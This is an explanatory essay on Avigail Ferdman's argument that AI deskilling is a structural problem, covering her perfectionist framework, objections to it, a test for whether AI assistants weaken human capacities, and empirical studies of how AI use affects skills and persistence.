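# Avigail Ferdman's argument that AI deskilling is a structural problem

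## What Ferdman argues and what the argument assumes

Deskilling is the loss of an ability after a machine takes over the work that exercised it. Sociologists of labour popularised the term in the 1970s, writing about machinists and artisans whose skills were losing economic value because of automation. Philosophers of technology later extended it to moral judgement. The spread of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, has since started a wider debate about what people lose when they let machines write, plan and decide for them.

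In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), Avigail Ferdman argues that heavy reliance on AI can weaken the basic abilities that enable people to live well. She considers it unrealistic to expect people to prevent this by willpower, because they develop those abilities in response to their surroundings, so the surroundings need attention. *AI & Society* published the article online on 5 November 2025, and it fills thirteen pages of the 2026 volume. It is a work of philosophy in which Ferdman cites other researchers' studies of AI users but presents no data of her own.

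Ferdman heads the Technology Ethics Lab at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, according to the Samuel Neaman Institute's *Avigail Ferdman* page, which also lists a grant for research on AI and human capacities. Much of the framework was already in place two years before the article. Ferdman (2023), in *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances*, took social media, ChatGPT and driverless cars as cases and asked what each does to the abilities of the people who use it. (That paper belongs to the 2024 volume of *Philosophy & Technology*, so it often carries the later date.)

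### Skills and capacities

Ferdman uses "skill" to mean a learned, improvable ability in a particular activity, such as hunting, basket-weaving, coding or navigating. People have dropped skills throughout history, often without regret, because they spent the time learning something else. A capacity is more general and closer to what Aristotle meant by a virtue.

Ferdman discusses four groups of core human capacities. Epistemic capacities cover thinking, weighing reasons and forming beliefs, along with practical wisdom, which is doing the right thing in the right way for the right reason. Social capacities cover moral conduct and the care involved in friendship and love. Creativity is the ability to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways without relying on luck or a mechanical procedure. The will is the ability to make an effort, overcome difficulty and persevere towards something worth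 having. Ferdman also counts physical capacities among the core capacities but omits them from this article.

Ferdman treats the will as "a meta-capacity of sorts" because developing any other capacity is hard and so requires willpower.

Ferdman cares about capacities because of a theory she calls Developmental Perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in doing characteristically human things well, whether or not the person wants to. The developmental version stresses growing into those abilities and then using them competently. She takes the details largely from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who describes flourishing as a sequence in which a person exercises a capacity in some activity, and the activity yields something valuable, such as knowledge or friendship. The result alone is not enough. For example, reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement for someone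 who climbs it, but not for someone flown there by helicopter. Ferdman concluded in her earlier paper, by the same reasoning, that a fine text from a chatbot adds nothing to the flourishing of the person who asked for it.

So Ferdman can be relaxed about lost skills and still hold that capacity-deskilling, her term for the weakening or stunted growth of a core capacity, "should always be a cause for worry".

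### The argument in five steps

Ferdman does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People flourish by developing their core human capacities and exercising them competently.
2. People acquire these capacities much as they acquire skills, by gaining agential control over them through a long process of habituation.
3. Habituation takes practice, mentors, embodied contact with other people, and a shared sense that the capacity is worth having.
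4. The social and material environment supplies these conditions or withholds them.
5. It is therefore unreasonable to expect people in a poor environment to keep up their capacities by willpower. Only "virtuous superheroes" could do it.

From there she concludes that people owe it to one another to maintain environments in which capacities can grow.

Agential control, in the second step, is the ability to start an activity oneself and adjust it as it unfolds. Ferdman contrasts it with mere habit, which something in the environment triggers. Someone who acts in response to a prompt is to that extent less skilled than someone who starts unprompted. People develop agential control through habituation. They have to try, make mistakes, put up with disappointment and refine what they do case by case, because they cannot learn a skill by being told about it. In the process, they move from a novice's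 reliance on rules to an expert's fluent response to the situation.

In the third step, Ferdman explains why this is hard to do alone. A good mentor passes on both a technique and the conviction that it matters, until the learner holds that conviction as their own. Ferdman calls the result shared valuing. Societies do the same through families, colleagues and fellow citizens.

The requirement of embodied contact is the weakest part of the argument. Ferdman argues that people recognise one another as moral beings spontaneously when they can hear a voice and meet a gaze, whereas on a screen the same recognition takes effort. She writes that successful habituation "must" include an embodied component, but then grants that people might come to share a valuation entirely online, only with much more difficulty. Her earlier paper also acknowledged that for some neurodivergent or socially anxious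 people, online contact may be the better place to exercise social capacities. The argument needs only the weaker claim that some environments make habituation harder, but that claim is compatible with a good deal of successful learning at a distance.

The second step is also in some tension with the fourth. Ferdman distinguishes skilled activity from habit by saying that the skilled person is not responding to a trigger. Yet she describes a good environment as one that triggers people's capacities, as a library does by inviting them to read. Presumably the difference is that the library leaves the reading to them. If so, what prompts an activity matters less than her definition suggests, and how much of the work the person does matters more.

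These steps create a feedback loop. People learn to value the higher levels of a capacity by going through the long process of reaching them, so someone who has developed it only shallowly feels no pull towards getting better. Once enough people are in that position, a newcomer finds fewer mentors who have the know-how and less agreement that it is worth acquiring. Ferdman's example is critical thinking, which in her account could waste away across a society in this way without anyone deciding to give it up. She describes the mechanism but does not estimate how fast it would run or how many people it would take.

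### What makes the problem structural

Ferdman argues that AI deskilling is only partly a matter of personal failing. A follower of Aristotle might say that people have a duty to themselves to cultivate their capacities, and that those who let a chatbot do their thinking neglect it. Ferdman does not deny this duty, but she points out that Aristotle himself thought human flourishing required a well-ordered city.

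The phrase about superheroes comes from Carl Mitcham, a philosopher of technology who argued in 2024 that engineering needs a political philosophy as well as an ethics. Ferdman's account of the will gives the phrase extra force. Restraint is one of the capacities at stake, and a tool that removes effort also removes occasions to practise restraint. The usual advice to people worried about relying on AI, which is to exercise restraint, therefore depends on an ability that their environment may be weakening.

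Ferdman's argument does not require anyone to intend harm. Her example is social media, where designers who want only to keep people engaged can still end up steering them. Users are predictably unaware of this, and she does not blame them for it. She allows that some people will resist, so her thesis is not deterministic, but she thinks it is a poor plan to count on everyone doing so.

Ferdman's nearest predecessor is Shannon Vallor, who in 2015 applied the sociologists' vocabulary of deskilling to moral skills, using automated weapons, new media and social robots as examples. Ferdman borrows Vallor's phrase "arts of personhood" for what people stand to lose. In a talk on the same argument, *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, she presented her contribution as extending the worry from moral skill to the epistemic, social, creative and physical capacities and the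 will.

Ferdman and Vallor also differ over where to look for a remedy, though less than the word "structural" might suggest. In her earlier paper, Ferdman objected to Vallor's 2016 proposal that people living with distracting technology should cultivate self-control, arguing that products built to capture attention make self-control harder to develop. But Vallor had already warned in 2015 that market and cultural forces were not pushing technology towards moral improvement, and had raised the possibility of active intervention. Vallor had therefore already recognised that the environment matters, and Ferdman adds an account of how it affects the learning process.

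Ferdman moves the problem from persons to institutions, which invites an objection that Martin Sand makes to Mitcham in *Where to Political Philosophy of Technology?* (2026). Sand argues that individuals enact political schemes, so if people respond too weakly to moral reasons, politicians will too, and shifting the problem to politics "only moves it upwards". He was not answering Ferdman, since the journal accepted his paper two days before hers appeared. But the objection applies to her argument too, because whoever rebuilds the environment will need practical wisdom and determination, which are among the capacities she thinks are at risk.

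A partial answer is that reform requires resolve from a limited number of people at particular moments, while individual resistance requires it from everybody every day. But the feedback loop Ferdman describes weakens this answer over time, because a public that has stopped valuing a capacity is unlikely to elect anyone to restore it. If the loop is real, the argument supports acting early.

### Whether a capacity differs from a skill

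The claim that losing a capacity is always bad, while losing a skill may be harmless, is closer to a definition than a finding. If we grant the first premise, any weakening of a core capacity takes something away from a person's flourishing, whatever else it brings them. The difficulty is in deciding whether someone has lost a capacity or a skill.

Ferdman includes writing in her list of skills, next to basket-weaving. Two years earlier, she had treated it as a prime example of exercising the capacity to create. Following the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, she argued that a first draft is typically an original idea badly expressed, that the writer's dissatisfaction with it guides the rewriting, and that someone who starts from generated text misses this.

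The two passages are compatible, because people think and create by doing particular things, most of which are skills. Dropping one skill leaves the capacity intact as long as other activities still use it. Ferdman accepts this. She does not object to washing machines, and in the earlier paper she considered the person who lets ChatGPT write and spends the time saved composing music. She replied that a single convenience can become a general practice. If delivery robots and driverless cars become the normal way to run errands, planners will build streets for them, walking will become less pleasant, and people will walk even less, including those who never used the robots.

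The distinction still holds, but it depends on how much else is left in a person's life, so nobody could tell from one tool or one lost skill that capacity-deskilling had taken place.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract that does not mention Ferdman, starts from a similar puzzle about why it seems wrong to ask a language model whom to date, or to use one to write a first academic essay, but not to use a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator. Its answer is based on autonomy: people should avoid losing the skills on which individual or collective self-government depends. These include general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that keep democratic decision-making going, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, with moral cognition as the main example. The abstract supports this view with four arguments, which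 concern the danger of unhealthy dependence, the case of an electromagnetic pulse, the value people place on autonomy, and the right to an open future.

The autonomy test is easier to apply to a single skill than Ferdman's test, since one can ask whether a person could still run their own life without that skill. It also classifies skills differently, because some quite specific ones would count as fundamental, while much of creativity and friendship might not. The weak spot is the category of things that AI cannot simulate, which ties a moral boundary to technical limits that have been changing quickly. And if a machine cannot do something, it is unclear what it would mean to hand that task over to it.

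Carlo Ludovico Cordasco made a blunter challenge in June 2026, after the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Anthropic's model Claude. In *No, AI won't deskill students*, which does not name Ferdman either, he argued that losing a skill nobody needs any more is not a loss. In his view, the calculator did not deskill anyone, because people stopped needing to do long division by hand and then lost the ability.

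Cordasco's general argument is a dilemma. If AI does a task badly, people still need the skill, and students who neglect it will hand in bad work and get bad marks until they learn. If AI does the task well, they can let the skill go. He admits there is an intermediate case, in which a student still needs a skill but takes a course that never reveals this. He blames this on lax assessment, an old problem that AI has made acute. He would also protect some early stages of learning and have pilots and surgeons maintain certain abilities, since they must carry on when the equipment fails.

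Cordasco's argument about skills is persuasive, and Ferdman could accept most of it, but it does not address capacities. He deliberately considers only abilities that still have some practical use, and sets aside the independence and pleasure that people get from being good at things. For a perfectionist, this omits the main point, that thinking has value beyond the results it produces. A commenter under the essay observed that lifting heavy weights still benefits people even though a machine can do it.

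His safeguard also depends on somebody marking the work. Nobody marks how a person treats their friends or decides what to do with the next ten years, so in those parts of life people can go a long time without noticing that they need a capacity that has weakened. Cordasco's messy case may be an exception inside a well-run university, but it is probably the usual situation elsewhere.

Cordasco does challenge Ferdman on the feedback loop, arguing that judging and producing are separate skills. Football coaches are often mediocre players, and a good editor can say exactly what is wrong with a novel they could never have written. If he is right, people can value a mastery they lack, and shared valuing might outlast a decline in practice. He concedes, though, that judgement needs training too, and that something has to make students judge and correct them when they judge badly. That training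 again requires the mentors and institutions of Ferdman's third premise. It is still disputed whether assessing a machine's output exercises the will as fully as starting the work oneself, and Ferdman's account of agential control implies that it does not.

### What remains without perfectionism

The first premise, perfectionism, provides all the reasons to care about the others, and Ferdman said in 2023 that her goal was to apply it, not to defend it. She did argue that if perfectionism is true, an underdeveloped capacity is a harm, not just a missing benefit. One of her examples, from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, concerns children whom a totalitarian state keeps ignorant of crucial facts about the world. Their lives go badly in one respect even if they are happy and successful. Another line of thought treats undeveloped potential as waste, and waste as bad in itself.

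Neither is likely to persuade someone who doesn't already accept perfectionism. The state is deceiving the children, and a reader's discomfort may be about the deception. Ferdman's AI users have no such oppressor, which is part of her thesis. She also considers people who are content not to develop their capacities, and replies that a good life depends on both how well a person feels it is going and how far they realise their potential. This reply restates perfectionism, which anyone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure or getting what one wants will already have rejected.

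The middle steps of the argument do not depend on perfectionism. They claim that people learn by practice and from one another, and that their surroundings help or hinder this learning. These are claims about human development that can be tested against evidence, and readers of any philosophical persuasion can accept them. The fifth step needs only the modest principle that morality should not demand heroics. Sand, despite his doubts about Mitcham, also excuses people from moral demands that require too great a sacrifice. A reader who rejects the first premise can therefore still accept the explanation of how capacities decline, but needs another reason to care about the decline.

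Autonomy is one candidate, as in the fundamental-skills proposal, and harm to the community is another. In *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)* (2026), Eric Schliesser replied to Cordasco using a myth from Plato's *Phaedrus*. In the myth, the god Theuth presents his invention of writing to an Egyptian king, who fears that it will ruin people's memory. Ferdman opens her article with the same dialogue, though Schliesser does not mention her. He reads the king as a regulator who decides whether someone else's invention may circulate. On this reading, beyond weighing the skill gained against the skill lost, the king worries about officials who take the written record for the facts and about users whose new confidence unsettles the community. This complaint is structural and does not depend on a theory of flourishing, but it no longer applies if the officials check their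 facts, even if their memories have become poor.

A third option is Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, on which a just society ensures that people have real opportunities and lets them decide whether to use them. Ferdman distinguishes her position from Nussbaum's by holding that only the exercise of a capacity counts towards flourishing. Someone persuaded by Nussbaum would object to an environment that removed the chance to think or plan for oneself, but not to one that kept the chance open and let most people pass it up. Ferdman wants environments to encourage people to exercise their capacities as well as permit it, and that demand depends on the premise she leaves undefended.

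It also raises a question of legitimacy. Sand, drawing on the philosopher Charles Larmore, holds that political philosophy begins where reasonable people keep disagreeing about ethics but still need a decision. A standard example is disagreement about what makes a life go well. If a public body reshaped its citizens' tools so that they would exercise abilities they were content to neglect, it would owe them a justification they could accept, and many of them are not perfectionists. An appeal to autonomy would probably persuade more of them, but it would justify less intervention, since it gives no grounds for objecting to a tool that leaves its users self-governing but uncreative.

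## How to judge whether an AI tool weakens human capacities

The fourth step of Ferdman's argument concerns people's surroundings, and applying it to a particular tool requires a way to describe what those surroundings do to people. Ferdman uses the concept of an affordance, from the psychology of perception. James Gibson introduced the term in 1979 to mean a possibility for action that an environment offers to a particular creature. For example, an adult can sit on a low wall, but a baby can't.

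Ferdman stresses that affordances can invite actions as well as make them possible. A library, for example, invites reading, which exercises people's epistemic and social capacities. A smartphone invites swiping, clicking and scrolling, which are separate, repeatable actions with little connection to other people or to one another. People can also read books on a phone, but what matters is which of the many possible actions stand out. In her 2023 paper, Ferdman gave the example of X, formerly Twitter, where people can have a subtle conversation but the scoring of posts makes it more tempting to write for likes.

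An environment's field of affordances is the whole range of actions it invites. The field is narrow when it gives people few occasions to use their capacities. Ferdman argues that a narrow field becomes a moral problem when it results from affordance shrinkage, a loss of possibilities so systematic, enduring and entrenched that people stop looking for ways to make up for it. On X, the scoring applies to every post and serves the company's finances. Users who come to care about their scores also lose the motive to look for better conversation elsewhere.

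Ferdman calls an environment capacity-hostile if it restricts the development and exercise of capacities and discourages people from compensating. A capacity-conducive environment actively encourages people to develop and exercise their capacities. In a talk on the same argument, Ferdman associated good environments with practice, challenge, discernment and flow.

### Six questions about a tool

Ferdman proposes three axes for analysing AI tools. They are the field of affordances, the level of embodied engagement, and the level of intersubjectivity, which is how far people do things with others and learn from them. Her other criteria are spread through the article, and she does not arrange them as a checklist. The questions below come from her framework, but their order does not:

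1. What activity does the tool affect, and which core capacities does that activity exercise?
2. Which parts of the activity does the tool take over, and which does it leave to the user?
3. What happens on the three axes?
4. If the field narrows, is the narrowing systematic, enduring and entrenched?
5. Does the tool, or the setting in which people use it, discourage them from exercising the same capacities elsewhere?
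6. What do the answers add up to across all the tools in a person's life?

Ferdman uses the washing machine as an example of a harmless technology. It takes over drudgery and repetition, and owning one doesn't discourage people from making an effort in the rest of their lives. It does somewhat less well on the third question, because people who used to wash clothes together also had each other's company. But they could find company in other ways, so the answer to the fifth question is enough to judge the machine harmless.

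A tool that leaves all the important decisions to its user can still weaken the judgement those decisions need. In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people can recall working knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and that they find out whether it is any good only by acting on it and seeing the result. When routine work is automated and a person handles only the exceptions, which are the hardest cases, that person loses the practice needed to handle them well.

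A 2024 exchange concerned whether the test should also cover non-digital artefacts such as the washing machine. Wittingslow (2024), in *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function*, welcomed Ferdman's use of affordances. He argued that philosophers of engineering can explain what makes a Tomahawk missile a good bomb, but not whether it is a good thing to have, and that asking what an artefact does to human capacities would help them judge the latter. But he objected that she had confined the framework to digital technology without explaining what made it special. He saw no difference in kind between digital affordances and others.

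Ferdman (2024), in *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, conceded this about three weeks later but defended a moral distinction. She replied that digital systems spread very quickly, can replace valuable human activity, and can change what people value. She added that many are so easy or addictive that using them takes no willpower. Her example was the navigation app, whose users follow instructions instead of gathering information from their surroundings and building it into a structured picture of the place.

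Both pieces concern Ferdman's 2023 paper and appeared more than a year and a half before the article on deskilling, so neither assesses the later argument. Her reply, which she offered as a sketch, rests on the claim that digital technology narrows the field of affordances more than other technology does. The car is a difficult case for this claim, because she described in 2023 how car-oriented planning had pushed pedestrians to the margins of public space, a systematic and enduring narrowing that happened without software. It seems safer to ask the same six questions about every technology and judge digital ones by the answers.

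### The artificial personal assistant

Ferdman's main example is the artificial personal assistant, her term for a language model that people use to organise and plan their lives and get advice.

Ferdman begins with the activity itself, in this case planning a life. She draws on David Heyd and Franklin Miller, who argued in 2010 that life plans partly constitute a person's identity. People decide what sort of person to be as they make plans, so there is no finished person whose good an outside planner could maximise. Ferdman contrasts this with the view that planning is a means of reaching goals a person already has, which would make a better planning tool simply welcome.

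The account of planning comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action. An intention's settling function is to close a question so that someone with limited time and attention can stop reopening it. Its coordinating function is to make a person's plans fit together over time and with other people's plans. Someone who decides in March to move to another city in the autumn has settled the question of where to live, and must then coordinate the lease, the job and the family.

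Planning uses nearly all the capacities on Ferdman's list. People have to weigh their values and judge what will work in their circumstances. They need social capacities because plans involve others, and because goals such as being a good parent come out of relationships. Plans are always incomplete, so people need creativity to deal with surprises. They also need the will to start planning and to resist handing the job over.

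How people use an AI assistant determines what it replaces. Ferdman imagines someone who asks it for a plan to find a soulmate, choose a career or resolve a quarrel with a friend. The assistant suggests one and adjusts it to the user's preferences and past behaviour, and the user carries it out. In Ferdman's view, this user follows a plan without having formed one. By her definitions, the behaviour is closer to a habit than to a skill, because the user is responding to the assistant's output. She considers this worse than forming one's own plan, even when the assistant's plan is good and fits the user's values.

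Ferdman's example is Sunsama, a scheduling app. Each morning it collects the user's tasks and calendar. It puts the tasks into free slots, moves them when something overruns, and reminds the user about meetings and breaks. But according to the review she quotes, it also prompts users to set the day's priorities and connect their tasks to their goals for the week. In Bratman's terms, the app does much of the coordinating, but the user still does a good deal of the settling, even if only when prompted, so Sunsama is a much milder case than the soulmate plan.

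It also exposes a gap in the argument, because Heyd and Miller are concerned with deciding who to be, and moving a task from two o'clock to three does not affect that. Ferdman closes the gap partly by observing that small decisions add up to larger goals, and partly by applying Bainbridge's point and treating daily choices as practice for life-changing ones. The analogy with the machine operator is imperfect, because operators need practice for the exceptions they still have to handle, whereas someone might give the assistant the life-changing decisions too. The objection would then depend on the perfectionist claim that people should make such decisions themselves, rather than on their being unprepared.

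People who follow the assistant's plan can also miss a chance to improve when it fails, because they can blame the assistant. If they had made the plan themselves, they would have a reason to look for their mistake.

On the first of the three axes, the field narrows because the assistant is always available and keeps offering more help, so asking it again becomes the obvious next step. For the other two axes, Ferdman compares the assistant with a friend. A friend gives advice out of care, and the two people come to know and trust each other by asking for advice and giving it. An assistant may accumulate facts about its user and produce text that sounds caring, but it has no shared experience with them. Someone who consults it instead of a friend therefore loses an opportunity for friendship, even if the advice is just as good.

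Whether the narrowing becomes entrenched depends on how far the assistant spreads. Ferdman worries about its scope, since one system can be companion, moral adviser, life coach and butler at once, connected to a person's other software. An assistant that runs the calendar, the messages and the shopping is harder to give up than a single scheduling app. On whether people can compensate elsewhere, she contrasts the assistant with a good human mentor, who withdraws as the learner improves, while the assistant remains available for every decision.

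Ferdman grants that using an assistant for a daily schedule, or as a sounding board for life goals, does not in itself make an environment hostile. Neither does handing over planning in a way that frees people to exercise their capacities in other activities. The environment becomes hostile, in her view, if people become overly dependent. The sixth question matters for the same reason. The same product could be harmless to someone who delegates only planning and still writes, finds the way and makes decisions unaided, but damaging to someone who delegates all of these and so has far fewer occasions to exercise those capacities.

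*Empathetic Large Language Models, the social capacities and human flourishing* (2025), which Ferdman co-wrote, applies the approach to chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. It grants that they hold some promise, but argues that AI companions, as people now use them, are likely to impoverish social capacities and could isolate users further from anyone able to offer real friendship. This threat is more direct than the planning assistant's, because the tool replaces the relationship in which people would exercise those capacities. The fifth question is still open, because a companion that someone uses to rehearse a difficult conversation may lead them back to other people, and the paper recommends designing for that.

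### Where the test can go wrong

Ferdman argues that a user who asks for a plan initiates a request while the assistant does the settling and coordinating, although asking seems to be just the kind of initiation she says is missing. Her argument is convincing if the user accepts the first draft, but much less so if the user rejects two proposals and rewrites the third, since settling consists of choosing between options. Her own description allows for such refinement. The second question should therefore be about how much the user deliberates, whoever produced the first draft.

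A human secretary might also fail the test. Executives have long let secretaries run their diaries, and people pay coaches to suggest what to do with their lives. Ferdman could reply that a coach is at least another person, and so does better on the embodied and intersubjective axes, and that a good coach tries to become unnecessary. She could add that few people have a secretary, whereas an AI assistant on every phone could change what a whole society practises and values. This last reply is the strongest because it is structural. But a secretary who keeps the same diary for thirty years never becomes unnecessary, and few would say that the employer's capacities had weakened. If the explanation is that the employer is free to think about larger things, it could apply equally to people who use software.

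Embodiment raises a different difficulty, because it matters less for reasoning than for the capacities Ferdman uses to defend it. Her case draws on moral attention and friendship, where a voice and a gaze plausibly matter. Yet her model of a good environment is the library, where people read alone, and a book would do badly if scored mechanically on all three axes. Ferdman can reply that capacities rarely work in isolation and that people learn from others to value hard thinking. This shows that a thinker needs company at some point, but every tool for thinking need not provide it. Anyone using the test would do better to weight the axes according to the capacities identified in the first question.

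Ferdman also gives no threshold for when a tool counts as hostile. She writes of "sufficient" action possibilities and an "adequate" field, and in 2023 she explicitly set aside the analysis of how intensely people exercise a capacity. Two careful people could therefore agree on every fact about a tool and still disagree about whether it is hostile. She presents the framework as a starting point for evaluation, and it does support comparisons. For example, a planning app that makes its users choose their own priorities is better than one that chooses for them, other things being equal. But a parent or regulator deciding when to step in also needs a threshold.

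The fifth question is the easiest to abuse, because a critic can assume that people waste the time they save and a defender can assume that they use it to learn new skills. Only evidence about what users do with that time can decide between these assumptions.

### How people use assistants

Ferdman describes personal assistants as one of the fastest-growing uses of language models, relying mainly on a 2025 ranking that put "organizing my life" second and "finding purpose" third. Zao-Sanders compiled that ranking for *How People Are Really Using Gen AI* (2025) from online posts, with Reddit the richest source. He rated each use by its perceived usefulness and the scale of its impact, so a high rank doesn't mean a use is common. Even the top use, therapy and companionship, made up only about 4% of his data, as he later explained in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (2025).

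The pattern in usage logs is different. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues done with OpenAI, classified messages by topic. About 78% involved practical guidance, writing or seeking information, while 1.9% involved relationships and personal reflection.

These figures undermine the claim that life-planning ranks near the top, but they do not show that it is rare. Practical guidance is a broad category that includes tutoring, how-to advice and help with health and fitness, so a request to plan someone's week could well fall under it. The two methods also measure different things. Log studies count messages, so a question about leaving a marriage counts the same as a request to translate a menu, while forum posts show what people feel strongly enough to write about. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) considered both sources in *Brainrot* and concluded that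 people increasingly rely on assistants for personal advice, noting that about 70% of ChatGPT traffic had nothing to do with work. But that share also includes many ordinary factual lookups. To support Ferdman's argument, we would need to know how much of any one person's planning goes through the assistant, which neither source measures.

The newer rankings do not settle it. "Organizing my life" fell to fourteenth in Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026), but the sample had grown roughly tenfold, to 12,637 uses, and now included LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. The fall may reflect the new sources as much as any change in behaviour. Ferdman would presumably also count relationship advice, which ranked seventh, and "enhanced decision-making", which ranked thirteenth, as parts of planning a life.

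More importantly, people have increasingly handed over the task itself since she wrote. According to Zao-Sanders, Anthropic found that the share of conversations in which users delegated a task outright rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to produce something or complete a task at work as outside it. Outside work, asking for information is still the largest category. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual accounts and excludes the company's coding tool, Codex, so it probably understates delegation in business and technical work. These figures can also count editing a paragraph as "doing", so they do not measure how many people have an assistant that books, buys and replies for them.

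With an assistant of that sort, the user no longer even carries out the plan. By Ferdman's reasoning this should be worse, since practical wisdom comes from experience of acting in the world. But a user who delegates the execution can still make the decision. Someone who decides to visit a sister and has software buy the train ticket has still formed a plan. If the software also suggests whom to visit and when, the user has handed over a good part of the planning.

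## What studies of AI users show

Usage figures indicate how much people hand over to AI, but Ferdman's argument also depends on what happens to them afterwards. It needs four empirical claims:

1. Using AI weakens people's performance when they work without it.
2. The loss reaches general capacities as well as skills at particular tasks.
3. Willpower is an inadequate defence.
4. The environment changes the outcome.

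Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A doctor could get worse at one kind of examination without becoming a worse thinker. A capacity could also be in decline even if anyone who tried to protect it would succeed.

### Performance without AI

Ferdman cites a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that helps detect adenomas. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the software, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. According to the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before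 and 22.4% of 648 after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The study was observational and included only 19 endoscopists. According to a summary by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the researchers excluded some patients who would have distorted the comparison, such as those with a history of bowel resection. But critics point to remaining differences between the two groups of patients. All four centres adopted the software, so the researchers had no centre without it for comparison.

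The researchers had expected experience to protect doctors. In comments published by The Hospitalist, they said they were surprised that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, and concluded that AI can influence even highly skilled practitioners. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three. But eye-tracking research offers a plausible mechanism for AI's influence. It has found that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance when they use such software, perhaps because they wait for its markers instead of searching systematically.

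The Polish doctors already knew how to find adenomas. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

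The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that the programmers without AI ran into and had to fix. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

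This is a randomised experiment, so it supports a causal conclusion much better than the colonoscopy study. But it is small, covers about an hour, and shows that people learned less, not that they lost skills they already had. Ferdman's definition of capacity-deskilling includes stunted growth, so both results are relevant to her. The difference between losing a skill and never developing it matters for her feedback loop, because a doctor whose detection rate has slipped can remember being better and may want to recover, while a beginner who never got far has no such memory.

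Shen and Tamkin cite experiments in which AI improved people's writing or data analysis, but the improvement disappeared once they worked without it. Those people may have been as able afterward as they were before, so such results do not support a claim of deskilling.

### From skills to capacities

Spotting adenomas and using Trio are both skills in Ferdman's sense. A decline in spotting adenomas is dangerous for patients, but neither result is much evidence about anyone's ability to reason, care for others or persevere.

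Ferdman also cites a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues as evidence that critical thinking is eroding. Knowledge workers in the survey reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. These are self-reports, and people can think less about a task because it has become easier, without becoming less able to think.

Ferdman regards the will as necessary for developing every other capacity, so it is a better place to look for a general effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It reports three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants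 could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and set three more problems of the same kind.

Participants could skip any problem. They lost nothing by skipping or by answering wrongly, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. These are the results for the last three problems:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
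|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI. As a result, the researchers kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the control group, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group.

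In the second experiment, participants took a screening test before anyone had access to AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the gap in skipping was no longer significant. So the evidence that AI reduces persistence rests mainly on the reading experiment, the smallest of the three. The evidence that AI reduces unaided performance is firmer, because the effect appeared in all three experiments.

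Even a solid result on skipping would not establish Ferdman's claim, which concerns a lasting ability to pursue something worth having. The experiments took about 15 minutes, and the problems had no value to the participants beyond a fixed payment of a few dollars. Someone who has just lost an effortless source of answers may be annoyed or find the next problem tedious by comparison, but recover by the evening. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether they build up with daily use.

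The experiments also did not test whether the loss spreads to other activities, because they tested people only on the subject they had used AI for, either fractions or reading. The results show that the effect can occur in two quite different subjects. To show damage to a general capacity, researchers would need to find that people who relied on AI for one kind of work gave up sooner on another kind.

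Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect might grow. The first is that people who see a machine finish tasks in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder and they turn to the machine again. This would be an individual version of the feedback loop that Ferdman describes for whole societies. The second is that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they can do. The experiments were not designed to test either explanation.

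Some evidence points to a longer effect on knowledge. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI had lasting deficits in performance. But the trial concerns what students retained from a course, which is again closer to a skill than to a capacity. None of these experiments covers planning a life or keeping a friend, the central activities in Ferdman's example.

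### Willpower and the design of tools

Shen and Tamkin had a problem while preparing their experiment that provides some of the most suggestive evidence about willpower. In their first pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They made the instructions stricter for a second pilot of 107 people, and about a quarter still used it. They then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens, and confirmed that nobody in the group without AI was using it.

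Telling people not to use AI worked badly, and changing the conditions seems to have worked well, as Ferdman would predict. However, the second platform may have attracted more conscientious people. The programmers in the pilots were also doing a paid job and had little reason to care whether they learned Trio. Someone who wants to learn might find it easier to resist using AI.

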